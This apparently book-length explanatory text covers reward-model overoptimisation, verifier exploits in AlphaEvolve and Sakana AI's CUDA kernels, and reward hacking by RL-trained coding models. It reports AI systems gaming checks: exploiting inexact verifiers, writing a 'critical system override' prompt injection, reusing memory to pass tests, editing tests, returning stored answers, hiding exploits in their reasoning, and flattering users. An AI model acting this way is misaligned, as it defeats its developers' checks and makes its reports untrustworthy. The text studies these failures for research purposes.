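To measure how far each method had moved from the starting policy, they used the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL. For each response *y*, it compares the probability under the new policy, π(y), with the probability under the starting policy, π₀(y), and averages the logarithm of the ratio over the new policy's responses:

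KL = E[ log( π(y) / π₀(y) ) ]

KL is zero if the two policies are the same. If the new policy gives only responses that together had a tenth of the probability under the old one, and keeps their relative proportions, each becomes ten times as probable and KL is ln 10, or about 2.3. For best-of-*n* sampling, Gao and colleagues calculated KL with the formula ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*.

The gold scores followed simple curves when the researchers plotted them against *d*, the square root of KL. For best-of-*n* sampling the curve was:

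R = d(α − βd)

For reinforcement learning it was:

R = d(α − β log d)

*R* is the gold score relative to the starting policy, which scores zero. In the first formula, α is the initial rate of improvement, and in both, β controls how quickly further optimisation turns harmful. The researchers found these formulas by trying different forms on their data rather than deriving them from theory. They don't expect the second one to hold near *d* = 0, where its slope is infinite.

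Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.25 in the best-of-*n* formula. The gold score then peaks at *d* = α/(2β) = 2, where KL is 4 and *n* is about 148, and falls back to zero at *d* = α/β = 4.

| Samples per prompt (*n*) | *d* | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0 |

Nobody is likely to draw 24 million samples per prompt, so with these values, best-of-*n* sampling would waste effort long before it did worse than the starting policy. The peak does not show in the proxy score, which keeps rising roughly in proportion to *d*.

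The reinforcement learning curve falls more slowly after its peak than the curve for best-of-*n* sampling. Its slope is α − β − β log *d*, so the gold score peaks where log *d* = α/β − 1 and returns to zero where log *d* = α/β. The score therefore returns to zero at 2.7 times the value of *d* at its peak, compared with twice for best-of-*n*.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula from data with *n* up to 1,000, and it still fitted when they later ran the experiment up to 60,000. The values of α and β also changed smoothly with the size of the proxy model. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the language model could train against them for longer before the gold score fell. More data helped too, once there were at least 2,000 or so comparisons. With fewer, the proxies did little better than chance at predicting the gold model's choices. Quadrupling the number of comparisons helped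 substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times had no effect.

Reinforcement learning increased the KL divergence from the initial policy far more than best-of-*n* sampling did for the same improvement. "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" therefore warns against using KL to compare the two methods, because a policy can change in many ways that increase KL but have nothing to do with the reward.

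Gao and colleagues also compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger model gained less from optimisation because it started out better. They had expected it to overoptimise sooner, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL as the smaller model's, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was also similar. In contrast, Pan and colleagues found that more capable agents sometimes did much more damage in traffic and other simulated tasks. Two model sizes are too few to establish whether size affects overoptimisation.

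### Why the best-looking response disappoints

Part of the gap between proxy and gold scores has an ordinary statistical cause. Suppose that each response's score is its true value plus an independent error, and that both follow a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution is 3.24 on average, so the highest-scoring of 1,000 responses scores about 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.6.

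True value and error contribute equally to the spread of the scores, so on average each accounts for half of the winning score. The winner's true value is therefore about 2.3. Anyone who could select on true value directly would have got 3.24. With unequal spreads, true value accounts for this share of the score:

Var(true value) / (Var(true value) + Var(error))

Under these assumptions, a higher proxy score always means a higher expected true value, even if the gain is smaller than it looks. Gao and colleagues point out that this can't fully explain their experiments, in which the gold score fell while the proxy score rose.

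Errors with a *heavy tail*, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve, can produce such a fall. The Cauchy distribution, a standard example, looks much like a bell curve in the middle, but the largest of 1,000 draws from it is typically in the hundreds. No response has a true value that large, so the response with the largest error nearly always scores highest, and its true value is no better than average.

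| Samples | True value of the winner, normal error | True value of the winner, Cauchy error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 0.006 |

With normal error, drawing more samples keeps improving the result. With Cauchy error, 1,000 samples give a worse result than ten, and the gain in true value shrinks towards zero while the score keeps improving. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) is named after this kind of failure.

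If the error is independent of the true value, even heavy-tailed error can't push the expected true value below its starting level, because for any given error a better response is still more likely to be selected than a worse one. Optimisation can make the result worse than the starting level only if the errors are related to quality. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained on answers in which longer ones were always better, which would go on rewarding length after it stopped helping. They expect that this kind of error, which appears when the policy moves away from the reward model's training data, explains most of the fall in their gold scores. They had also seen optimised models write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

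### What later measurements added

Some newer methods train the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model, but this doesn't remove the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve Gao and colleagues used for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, with the judgements of another language model, GPT-4, in place of the gold score. Its error was half that of a quadratic curve in KL. A correction to discourage long answers changed the trade-off but did not stop the decline, and may have made it worse.

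Gao and colleagues never found a clean rule for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the true rewards of different responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The developer has *M* comparisons, and any given response is relevant to a given prompt with probability *p*. A policy that keeps its KL within a budget *K* can then improve the average true reward by at most:

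σ√(2 min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The first term in the minimum explains the square root in Gao and colleagues' *d*. Best-of-1,000 sampling has a KL divergence of 5.9, so it can gain at most √(2 × 5.9) = 3.4 standard deviations. Selecting directly on true value gains 3.24, close to the limit.

The second term comes from the data. Because the responses are independent, the developer knows nothing about any response that was never in a comparison, and *M* comparisons cover at most 2*M* responses. The policy can do no better than the best of those, and the maximum of many normal draws grows very slowly with the number of draws. With *p* = 0.5, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit by only 41%. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. With a smaller budget the developer misses some improvement, and a larger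 one risks overoptimisation.

They tested the rule by repeating Gao and colleagues' design with newer models, including a gold model with 70 billion parameters. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score each reached with best-of-*n* sampling, with *n* up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log *M*) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80% for √*M* and 57% for *M* itself. But log *M* without the square root explained 99.0%, and it fit slightly better than √(log *M*) when the labels were noisy. The square root's advantage was clearer for the two larger proxies. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence for steeply diminishing returns from extra comparisons than for the exact formula.

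The formula also gives only an upper limit on a policy's gain, so it does not describe the fall after the peak. Real reward models generalise from one response to similar ones, so they can learn about responses nobody compared, but their mistakes spread in the same way. As in the original study, a model stood in for the human raters. Aouad and colleagues selected among responses from a fixed policy and left tests with people and with policy training to later work.

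### KL penalties and early stopping

To limit over-optimisation, developers commonly subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to KL, so that the policy moves away from its starting point only where the reward model predicts a large enough gain. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this worked no better than stopping training early. Runs with different penalties got the same gold score at the same KL, and the penalty only made them settle sooner. It also allowed a higher proxy score at a given KL, which widened the gap between the two scores. The researchers caution that this result may depend on the training settings.

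A penalty can still be useful for other reasons. In the Minecraft project, it seems to have kept the agent from losing skills that had not yet earned any reward. But Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) note in *IR3* that such penalties often hold back the improvement developers want.

Early stopping is simple, but the developer has to know when to stop. The proxy score keeps rising after actual performance peaks, so the developer needs another measurement, such as new human ratings of the current policy's responses.

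Neither method gives much protection against a rare but enormous error. Suppose that a reward model is exactly right except about one response in a million, which it overrates by 1,000 points. True values have a standard deviation of 1, and the overrated response is of average quality. A policy that gives this response 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average score by about 10 points without any gain in true value. Its KL is:

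0.01 × ln(0.01 / 0.000001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99) ≈ 0.08

That is less than the 0.19 KL of best-of-2 sampling. If the scores were normally distributed with the same spread, a KL of 0.08 could raise the average by at most 0.57 points. A KL penalty therefore works much better when errors are mostly moderate. In ordinary training, though, a policy might never try such a rare response.

### Ensembles and fresh ratings

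Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models, each on a different random resampling of the comparisons, and averaged their predictions. This *ensemble* helps where models can extrapolate from the comparisons in different ways, because averaging cuts an error made by only one model to a third of its size. They also used disagreement among the models to choose which clips to show the raters, though on some tasks this worked worse than choosing clips at random.

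Averaging does not reduce errors that the models share. In the example with normal error, suppose that half of the error variance is shared by every model and half is independent. Averaging four models then cuts the total error variance from 1 to 0.625, which raises the winner's true value in a best-of-1,000 sample from 2.29 to 2.54. Even an infinite ensemble would reach only 2.65. If the errors were fully independent, four models would reach 2.90. Models trained on the same ratings probably share many errors, such as a bias toward long answers that the raters also had. Beigi and colleagues add that ensembles require a lot of computation when each member is a large language model.

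New ratings deal with shared errors more directly, provided the raters recognise the new behaviour as bad. Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning curve to estimate the benefit of splitting training into *k* equal stages and training a new reward model before each one. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score rises by:

βd log k

With α = 1, β = 0.25 and a total distance of *d* = 10, a single stage reaches a gold score of 4.2, and four stages would reach 7.7. The researchers had not tested either assumption, and the formula must fail at some point because it implies that the score could rise without limit as the stages get shorter.

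### Penalties based on correlation

Newer research examines what a developer can guarantee if the proxy is merely correlated with the true reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) uses a definition from earlier work, in which a proxy is *r*-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is *r* across the situations and actions that a trusted reference policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy did. This definition sets weaker requirements for the proxy than the one behind a theorem by Joar Skalse and colleagues, under which hardly any useful proxy is safe.

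The correlation says little about behaviour that the reference policy rarely shows, so an earlier method called ORPO penalises the policy for departing from it. ORPO measures the departure by the *chi-squared divergence*, χ². For each situation and action, it takes the ratio of the new policy's frequency to the reference policy's, subtracts 1, squares the result, and averages over the reference policy's behaviour. Liu and colleagues instead train the policy against the worst true reward that would still have the stated correlation. If *P* is the improvement in the proxy, and both rewards are measured in standard deviations under the reference policy, the improvement in true reward is at least:

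rP − √(1 − r²) √(χ² − P²)

With *r* = 0.8 and a proxy improvement of *P* = 1, a policy with χ² = 2 is guaranteed a true improvement of at least 0.8 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2. A policy that reaches the same proxy improvement with χ² = 5 has a lower bound of 0.8 − 0.6 × 2 = −0.4, so it might be worse than the reference policy.

This penalty is large for the rare error that KL barely penalized. The policy that gives the overrated response 1% of the time has a χ² of about 100, because it makes that response 10,000 times as common as before. The correlation between score and true value in that example is 0.71, and the score improves by 10 ÷ 1.41 = 7.1 standard deviations. The guaranteed improvement in true value is 0.71 × 7.1 − 0.71 × √(100 − 50) = 0, which equals the policy's actual gain.

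Liu and colleagues report better worst-case results than ORPO in five simulated environments. But to use either method as intended, the developer has to supply a value for *r*, and can only guess it without access to the true reward. The guarantee also covers only policies that stay within what the reference policy sometimes does. If an agent reaches a situation that the reference policy never reaches, for example by discovering a bug nobody had triggered before, the correlation places no limit on how bad the true reward there could be.

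Beigi and colleagues instead repair a language model after training. They compare its responses with those of the model it started from and train a network to reconstruct the reward that would explain the difference. They then split this reward into separate features, find those that contribute unusually strongly to known examples of reward hacking, and retrain the model with those features removed or penalised. They report that their method identifies such features with over 90% precision and keeps the model's other abilities within 3% of their original level. However, the method requires people to collect examples of the exploit first, just as Karl Sims had to see his creatures fall over before he could change the test.

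### When people approve of the wrong thing

All these methods try to stop a policy from exploiting differences between the reward model and the ratings, but the robot hand exploited a difference between the ratings and what the raters wanted. A reward model that predicted those ratings perfectly would still have rewarded the hand for hiding the gap, as would a larger ensemble or a model trained on more comparisons from the same camera. The white lines helped because they changed what the raters could see. Gao and colleagues say the main thing their experiments leave out is the difference between ratings and what raters want, because their gold model's labels were correct by definition.

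Even raters who can see everything may approve of the wrong thing. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, because the updated model flattered users. People may rate a flattering answer highly even when it serves them badly, and a score based on their approval would then favour flattery. Extra depth cues can't fix that. Longer-term measures of whether an answer helped might, but they arrive too slowly to score every response in training.

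For some tasks, developers can avoid human approval altogether by having a program check the result, as a test suite does for code.

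## Program search with language models: discoveries and false results

A program that checks results can score thousands of attempts without anyone rating them. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, pairs such a program with an evolutionary search in which a language model writes the mutations. It has improved on published results in mathematics but has also returned impossible scores when the checking program had a flaw.

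### One cycle of AlphaEvolve

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that improves an algorithm by changing its code. To start a search, the user supplies a description of the problem, a simple first program and a *verifier*, which is a program that checks each result and returns a score.

*Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes AlphaEvolve's search cycle. The system puts programs from a database into a prompt, and a language model writes a change to the code. The system compiles the changed program, and the verifier scores it. Only top-ranked, correct programs go back into the database, where later cycles can build on them. The ranking also considers variety, such as differences in program length, so that close copies of one program don't fill the database. Google DeepMind (2025) says that AlphaEvolve uses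 a fast model, Gemini Flash, to try many ideas and a more powerful one, Gemini Pro, for fewer but better suggestions.

This cycle never changes the language model's weights, but it can still find an exploit. If the model writes a particular exploit once in every 1,000 program changes, the exploit has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a search with 3,000 changes. If it outranks the other programs, the system stores it and shows it to the model again, and the model writes variations on it. The exploit then spreads through the stored programs much as the selection equation describes. A policy-gradient method could need an enormous number of updates to make such a rare strategy common, but here one appearance may be enough.

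### Results from 67 problems

In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems, most of which involved finding an object that makes some number as large or as small as possible. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in most cases and improved on it in several.

The team usually had AlphaEvolve write programs that search for the object instead of programs that output it directly. Each program had a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object so far. One slow call to the language model could therefore produce a program that quickly searched millions of candidates.

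| Problem | Best known result | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Most spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size in 11 dimensions | 592 | 593 |
| Most points on a 64 × 64 grid with no three forming an isosceles triangle | 110 | 112 |
| Side of the smallest cube that holds 11 unit cubes | 2.912 | 2.895 |
| Longest list of +1s and −1s in which the running sums of every *d*-th term stay between −2 and 2 | 1,160 | 380 |

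The last row shows one of the failures the team reported. The search reached only 200 terms until the researchers suggested sequences with a multiplicative pattern. Human advice also helped with the grid. Earlier researchers had suspected that 112 points would fit but had failed to find an arrangement in months of trying. AlphaEvolve found one in a few days, after the team gave it a hint that the best arrangements were probably nearly symmetrical, with most points close to the edge. Georgiev and colleagues think that AlphaEvolve is good at finding the right combination of standard ideas but is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new one.

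These problems suit the method because a candidate is much easier to check than to find. A short program can check every set of three points on the grid for an isosceles triangle. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) applies the same principle in a benchmark of hard problems, where a deterministic program can check candidate answers.

The grid check is *exact*, because it works in whole numbers and accepts an arrangement only if it has the required property. Many other problems involve areas, integrals or distances that a computer can only approximate, so their verifiers are inexact. In the sphere problem, the verifier added up the overlaps between neighbouring spheres. Rounding usually kept the total from reaching exactly zero, so the team accepted anything below about 10⁻²⁰ and then used a mathematical argument to show that an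 arrangement with no overlap exists nearby.

### Scores that were too good

One of the problems asks how few triangles a large graph can contain. A graph is a set of points with some pairs joined by lines, called edges. If half of the pairs are joined, the graph need not contain any triangles, but if two-thirds are joined, it must contain at least 22.2% of all possible triangles. The mathematician Alexander Razborov had already worked out the minimum for every proportion of edges, so the team could compare AlphaEvolve's answer with the correct curve.

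Each program returned 100 graphs. The verifier plotted each graph as a point, with its proportion of edges on the horizontal axis and its proportion of triangles on the vertical axis. It then joined neighbouring points with straight lines and measured the area underneath. A smaller area counted as better.

Razborov's curve bulges upward between certain points, so a straight line between two of them passes below it. Halfway between the two cases above, at 58.3% of edges, a graph must contain at least 11.9% of the possible triangles, but the line passes through 11.1%. AlphaEvolve spaced its graphs so that the lines cut off as much of these bulges as possible, and the area under the lines came out smaller than the true minimum. All 100 graphs could be valid, because the error came from the straight lines the verifier drew between them.

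The repair relied on the fact that the true curve never falls as edges are added and its slope never exceeds 3. The new verifier therefore drew a horizontal line to the left of each point and a line of slope 3 to its right, and measured the area under all of these lines. The true curve can't rise above any of them, so no choice of graphs can score better than the correct answer. With only the two graphs in the example, the new verifier would use 22.2% at the halfway point, and a program could lower that figure only by supplying a real graph near there. The search then converged on Razborov's curve.

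The first problem the team tried had a similar weakness. Its score involved integrals, which the verifier estimated numerically, and AlphaEvolve could propose any function. It always ended up with a highly irregular function that exploited the estimate and got an impossibly high score.

For example, the function sin²(100πx) is zero at every multiple of 0.01, but its average value is one half. A program that sampled it only at those points would calculate its integral as zero. The formula for the score in this problem divides by the square of an integral, so halving the estimate of that integral would quadruple the score if the rest of the calculation were correct.

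Georgiev and colleagues say that if they tried the problem again, they would allow only step functions, which are constant over intervals of a fixed width. The integral of a step function is a finite sum, so a program can calculate it without estimating the function's values between samples.

Accurate checks can be slow, though. For a problem about where a function last changes sign, the team compared a fast verifier that used rounded decimals with a slower one that used exact fractions. They called the fast one "leaky". A dip below zero too small for rounded arithmetic to detect would improve the score without improving the function.

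For a problem about infinitely long cylinders that all touch one another, the team guarded against a likely exploit. Two cylinders of radius 1 touch if their axes are exactly 2 apart, but this distance is hard to calculate accurately when the axes are almost parallel. The verifier therefore required every contact to lie inside a cube with sides of length 100, which ruled out cylinders that meet only very far away.

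### Language models inside the test

The team also tried two games in which the verifier used language models. In one, a program had to identify a hidden mathematical function. It earned 1,000 units for each correct answer and lost 10 units for each question it asked an "oracle", a cheap language model told not to reveal the function. Some questions led the oracle to reveal the function while explaining its answer, and the best programs became those that extracted it fastest. The researchers then limited the oracle to "yes" or "no", which worked better, but the cheap model still got many answers wrong.

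The other game was a logic puzzle with three doors hiding $0, $100 and $110. The program could ask two yes-or-no questions of guards who lied or told the truth according to fixed rules. AlphaEvolve soon found questions that would guarantee the $110 if the guards followed their rules. But cheap language models played the guards and often misunderstood complicated questions, so this strategy averaged only $83 over the 36 possible arrangements of guards and doors.

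Clearer wording raised the average to $94. The search then moved on to messages that told the guards to disregard their roles. The final message, which announced a "critical system override" and instructed the guard to answer truthfully, earned $110 every time. An unreliable verifier had scored the real solution lower than the exploit.

The exploit also arose differently from those in older evolutionary searches. Adrian Thompson's circuits changed through random bit flips and recombination, so any exploit could appear only by accident. In the puzzle, AlphaEvolve generated text proposing *prompt injection*, which means writing input that makes a language model ignore its instructions. A model trained on text about a technique can generate it directly, so an exploit is much more likely to appear in the first place.

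Language models can mislead each other even when they haven't been set up to play a game. *ACES* (Pourcel and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that generates Python programming puzzles and sorts them into an archive by the combination of skills each one requires. To make a new puzzle, the system picks a target combination and shows a language model examples from neighbouring parts of the archive, favouring difficult ones. It discards the new puzzle if no attempt solves it. In a separate step, a language model labels the skills involved.

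Comments in the generated programs misled the labelling model, which Dharna and colleagues cite as a case of a language model manipulating a labelling system to look more successful. Comments have no effect when a program runs, so they can't make a wrong answer solve a puzzle, but they can change how a language model describes the code. The archive makes this worse, because a mislabelled puzzle can become an example for the next one. Deleting comments before labelling would remove this influence, though misleading variable names could have a similar effect.

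### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models and evolutionary search to write *kernels*, the small programs that do intensive calculations on graphics chips. The company claimed many of its kernels were 10 to 100 times as fast as the standard versions in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library.

Outside programmers tested some of the kernels within days. One that Sakana AI had listed as about 150 times faster turned out to be roughly three times slower. It seemed to reuse memory that still held the correct answer from the PyTorch version, so it could pass the correctness check without doing the whole calculation. Sakana AI confirmed that its system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code, apologised and promised to revise its paper and results.

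Overwriting the memory with meaningless values before each test is a simple way to block this exploit. Sakana AI later made broader changes to the tests. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) write that existing kernel benchmarks have exploitable loopholes and test too narrow a range of conditions. Their replacement, robust-kbench, tests kernels under more varied conditions, and they report that a separate verification step accurately identifies incorrect kernels.

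Other researchers still have to screen the original archive of about 30,000 kernels before using it. In *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026), researchers review the code of the fastest kernel marked as correct for each of 59 problems. If the kernel games the test or merely calls PyTorch's own routines, they reject it and review the next fastest.

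Starting with the fastest kernels makes sense because ranking by speed concentrates the exploits at the top. Suppose that 2% of kernels exploit the test and that all of these appear faster than any legitimate kernel. With 100 kernels per problem, the fastest one will be an exploit in about 87% of problems.

### Move 37 and a wrong prediction

AlphaGo's Move 37 was a welcome surprise because DeepMind scored the program on winning, which was also the goal. In the kernel project, the goal was a fast and correct calculation, but the score required only a short running time and a match with the expected answer. In both projects, whether a surprising strategy with a high score was a success or an exploit depended on the verifier.

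Other game-playing programs have also found unconventional strategies, as AlphaGo did with Move 37. In an interview that Dharna and colleagues quote, David Silver describes how AlphaGo Zero, a successor that learned by playing against itself, took 40 days of training to rediscover the standard corner sequences that people had developed over thousands of years. It later dropped some of them in favour of its own, which professionals now study. In 2017, the poker program Libratus beat champions using large bets that weren't part of top-level play at the time.

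A surprising score is harder to interpret on an open research problem. Georgiev and colleagues thought they knew the complete answer to a question about polynomials whose roots add up to zero. The question compares the roots with the critical points, where the polynomial's derivative is zero. For degree 5, one part of their answer was a constant of 0.6, and they asked AlphaEvolve to confirm it by finding polynomials that ruled out any smaller constant. The best polynomial it found ruled out only values below about 0.543.

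The mathematicians had made a mistake, though it looked as if the search had stopped short. Their value of 0.6 required five real roots of equal size, some positive and some negative, that add up to zero. This is impossible because five is odd. The team proposed corrected formulas, and another mathematician later proved them.

In the triangle problem, AlphaEvolve's result also contradicted the theory, but there the theory was right and the verifier was wrong. The team could not settle either case from the scores alone and had to examine the graphs and polynomials behind them.

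### What an exact check leaves open

The strictest check in the study was a formal proof. A Kakeya set is a set of points that contains a line in every direction, and mathematicians want to know how small one can be. The team worked on grids where coordinates wrap around after a prime number *p*. In three dimensions, one of AlphaEvolve's constructions has this many points whenever *p* leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 4:

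p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

For *p* = 5, that is 53 of the 125 points in the grid. A second AI system, Deep Think, wrote a proof for a construction of this kind, and a third, AlphaProof, translated it into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The proof in four dimensions was too difficult for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked it by hand.

Lean can verify that a proof establishes a theorem as written, but the written theorem may not mean what its author intended. For example, natural numbers in Lean can't be negative, so 0 − 1 equals 0. The statement *n* − 1 < *n*, which is true for all integers, is false when *n* is the natural number 0. Overlooking a detail like this can make a hard conjecture easy to prove or a true one impossible to prove.

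A verifier can also apply a correct test to too few cases. One problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can cover a 2,025 × 2,025 grid while leaving exactly one empty square in every row and column. AlphaEvolve's instructions asked for a method that worked on grids of any size, but the team scored its programs only on sizes that are perfect squares, such as 16, 25 and 36. It found programs that were optimal for every perfect square, including 2,025, where the answer is 2,112 tiles, but performed inconsistently on other sizes. The programs solved the competition's construction problem but not the general one in the instructions. Finding the tiling also doesn't prove that fewer tiles are impossible, which is the harder half of the competition problem.

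On a problem about how the sums and products of a set of numbers grow with the set's size, AlphaEvolve slightly beat the expected growth rate for the sizes tested. The team concluded that the improvement came from the small set sizes and would disappear as the sets grew. The calculations were correct, but the problem concerns the growth rate as the set's size approaches infinity.

Specifying a problem correctly can take longer than solving it. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed at most a few hours to set up a problem, but most of their problems were already stated precisely in the literature. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, found that specialists spent many months discovering constraints they had not stated and adjusting the score until the search produced valid solutions. The specialists noticed many of these details only after seeing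 early results.

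## Language models that pass coding tests without doing the task

AlphaEvolve never changes the weights of the language model that writes its programs, so an exploit it finds stays in that search. Developers who train a coding model by reinforcement learning also check its results with a program, but they use every score to update the model's weights. An exploit the model learns on one set of problems can then appear in its work on others.

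### From test results to updates

The training program gives the model a coding problem and samples several solutions. It runs each one against a set of tests and gives a reward of 1 if they all pass and 0 if any fail. It then adjusts the weights so that passing solutions become more probable and failing ones less probable. Developers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

Many of them use a policy-gradient method called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which normalises the rewards within each group of solutions to the same problem. If solution *i* has reward *r*ᵢ, its advantage is:

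Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

When one solution out of eight passes, the average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the passing solution has an advantage of 2.65 and each failure has an advantage of −0.38. When five of the eight pass, each passing solution has an advantage of only 0.77.

A pass therefore counts most on problems the model nearly always fails, which are also the problems where an exploit is most likely to be the only solution that passes.

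### What a pass leaves open

Tests run a program on a limited number of inputs, but the developer wants it to work on every possible input. A program that gives a wrong answer for 1% of possible inputs has a 37% chance of passing 100 tests whose inputs are drawn at random. A model that can see the tests can write a program that stores the expected answers and returns them, which passes every test but doesn't work on other inputs.

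The test software also has to run the program, compare the answers and record the result. If the submitted code can interfere with any of these steps, it can be recorded as passing without producing a correct answer. The kernel that seemed to reuse a stored answer in Sakana AI's tests exploited a fault of this kind.

Tests do avoid some of the errors of reward models. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning models, reports reward hacking against a reward model for helpfulness and notes that this can hurt performance on complex reasoning.

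### Exploits the model has read about

A language model can write an exploit described in its training data, as with the prompt injection in AlphaEvolve's logic puzzle. It may already have learned from code and documentation how test software starts, stops and reports results.

This head start can determine whether an exploit ever appears. If the program samples 256 solutions between updates, an exploit that the model writes once in 1,000 attempts has a 92% chance of appearing within ten updates. One that it writes once in a million attempts needs about 2,700 updates to have an even chance of appearing. The learning-time calculation for rare strategies applies only after the exploit has first appeared.

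Experiments with open models are consistent with this. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes an initially unsuccessful attempt to produce exploits by reinforcement learning alone, chiefly in two models from Alibaba's Qwen 3 family. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, succeeded with four open models after supplying the knowledge needed for the exploits. In one version of the experiment, they gave the models synthetic documents about how the test software works and did not mention exploits in the later training prompt.

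The four models then trained on 1,461 hard programming problems for 500 updates. Their reward came from ordinary test software, which the submitted code could interfere with. A stricter checker ran the same tests in isolation, but its results were not used in training. In all four models, the pass rate under the ordinary software rose above the rate under the stricter checker, and known exploits accounted for most of the gap. In their written reasoning, the two Qwen models left out the exploit or presented it as legitimate in about 30% of cases, and the other two models did so in nearly all cases.

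Hu, Wright and colleagues report in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* that training on documents that discuss the tendency of Anthropic's model Claude to reward hack can increase or decrease the behaviour, even if the documents don't explain how an exploit works. They describe the result as preliminary.

### A small share of bad examples

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task in which researchers can count exploits exactly. The model must combine a few given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target, using each number once. Given 3, 5 and 7, for example, it can reach 26 with 3 × 7 + 5. One file holds the puzzle and another holds the test, and the model can edit both. The reward depends on whether the test passes. The researchers separately check the answer against the original puzzle, but training never uses that result. An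 attempt that passes the test but fails the check counts as an exploit.

They first applied reinforcement learning directly to eight models. Two learned to exploit the test, and the other six got better at the puzzle.

Developers often fine-tune a model on solutions from a stronger one before reinforcement learning. The researchers therefore collected 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these, or fewer than 200, were exploits, which o4-mini produced without being asked when it could not find a correct solution. The common practice of filtering by test results can't remove exploits, since they pass the test by definition.

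After this fine-tuning, the models still almost never exploited the test. Reinforcement learning then led them to exploit it, in most cases within 100 updates. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, reached exploit rates of 80–90% during training and over 96% in the final evaluation. As their exploit rates rose, they solved fewer puzzles legitimately. Two smaller models stayed below 20%, and Meta's Llama 3.1-8B hardly used exploits.

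To test whether the smaller models had seen too few exploits, Khalifa and colleagues fixed the fine-tuning set at 2,000 solutions and made 5%, 10% or 20% of them exploits. Llama 3.2-3B reached an exploit rate of about 80% in every case, but took longer when the share was smaller. Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19% with the smallest share and at roughly 45–52% with the two larger ones. Yet the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-3B had reached about 60% without any fine-tuning on o4-mini's solutions. Fine-tuning on mostly honest solutions may therefore have discouraged exploits even while introducing them.

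The earlier examples also affected which exploit a model used. After fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always altered the test. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had seen no examples, changed the puzzle to one it could solve.

The researchers then gave three of the trained models ordinary programming problems from HumanEval, a standard benchmark. They showed each model up to three tests per problem and hid the rest. Another language model judged whether each solution that passed the visible tests cheated, for example by returning stored answers. Its judgements agreed moderately to substantially with people's. The share of cheating solutions rose from 3% before any training to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. For Qwen3-8B it was 3% after fine-tuning and 17% after reinforcement learning.

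Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a general tendency to exploit proxies, because storing answers is a different trick from altering a test. That is plausible, but the share counts only solutions that passed the visible tests, so it would also rise if training on one narrow puzzle had made the models worse at solving ordinary problems honestly.

### Two models from one base

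DeepSeek's V3 and R1-Zero, which share an architecture and pretraining, allow a comparison at a much larger scale. V3's later training relied mainly on example answers. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) explains that R1-Zero's later training consisted only of reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct answers and for setting out its reasoning in the required format.

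In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave V3 and R1-Zero the same jobs, such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. The workspace offered shortcuts, but an honest solution was always available. V3 used these shortcuts at a rate of 0.6% (95% confidence interval 0.1–2.6%) and R1-Zero at a rate of 13.9% (10.0–18.5%). R1-Zero's rate was at least 17 times V3's in each of the four types of job.

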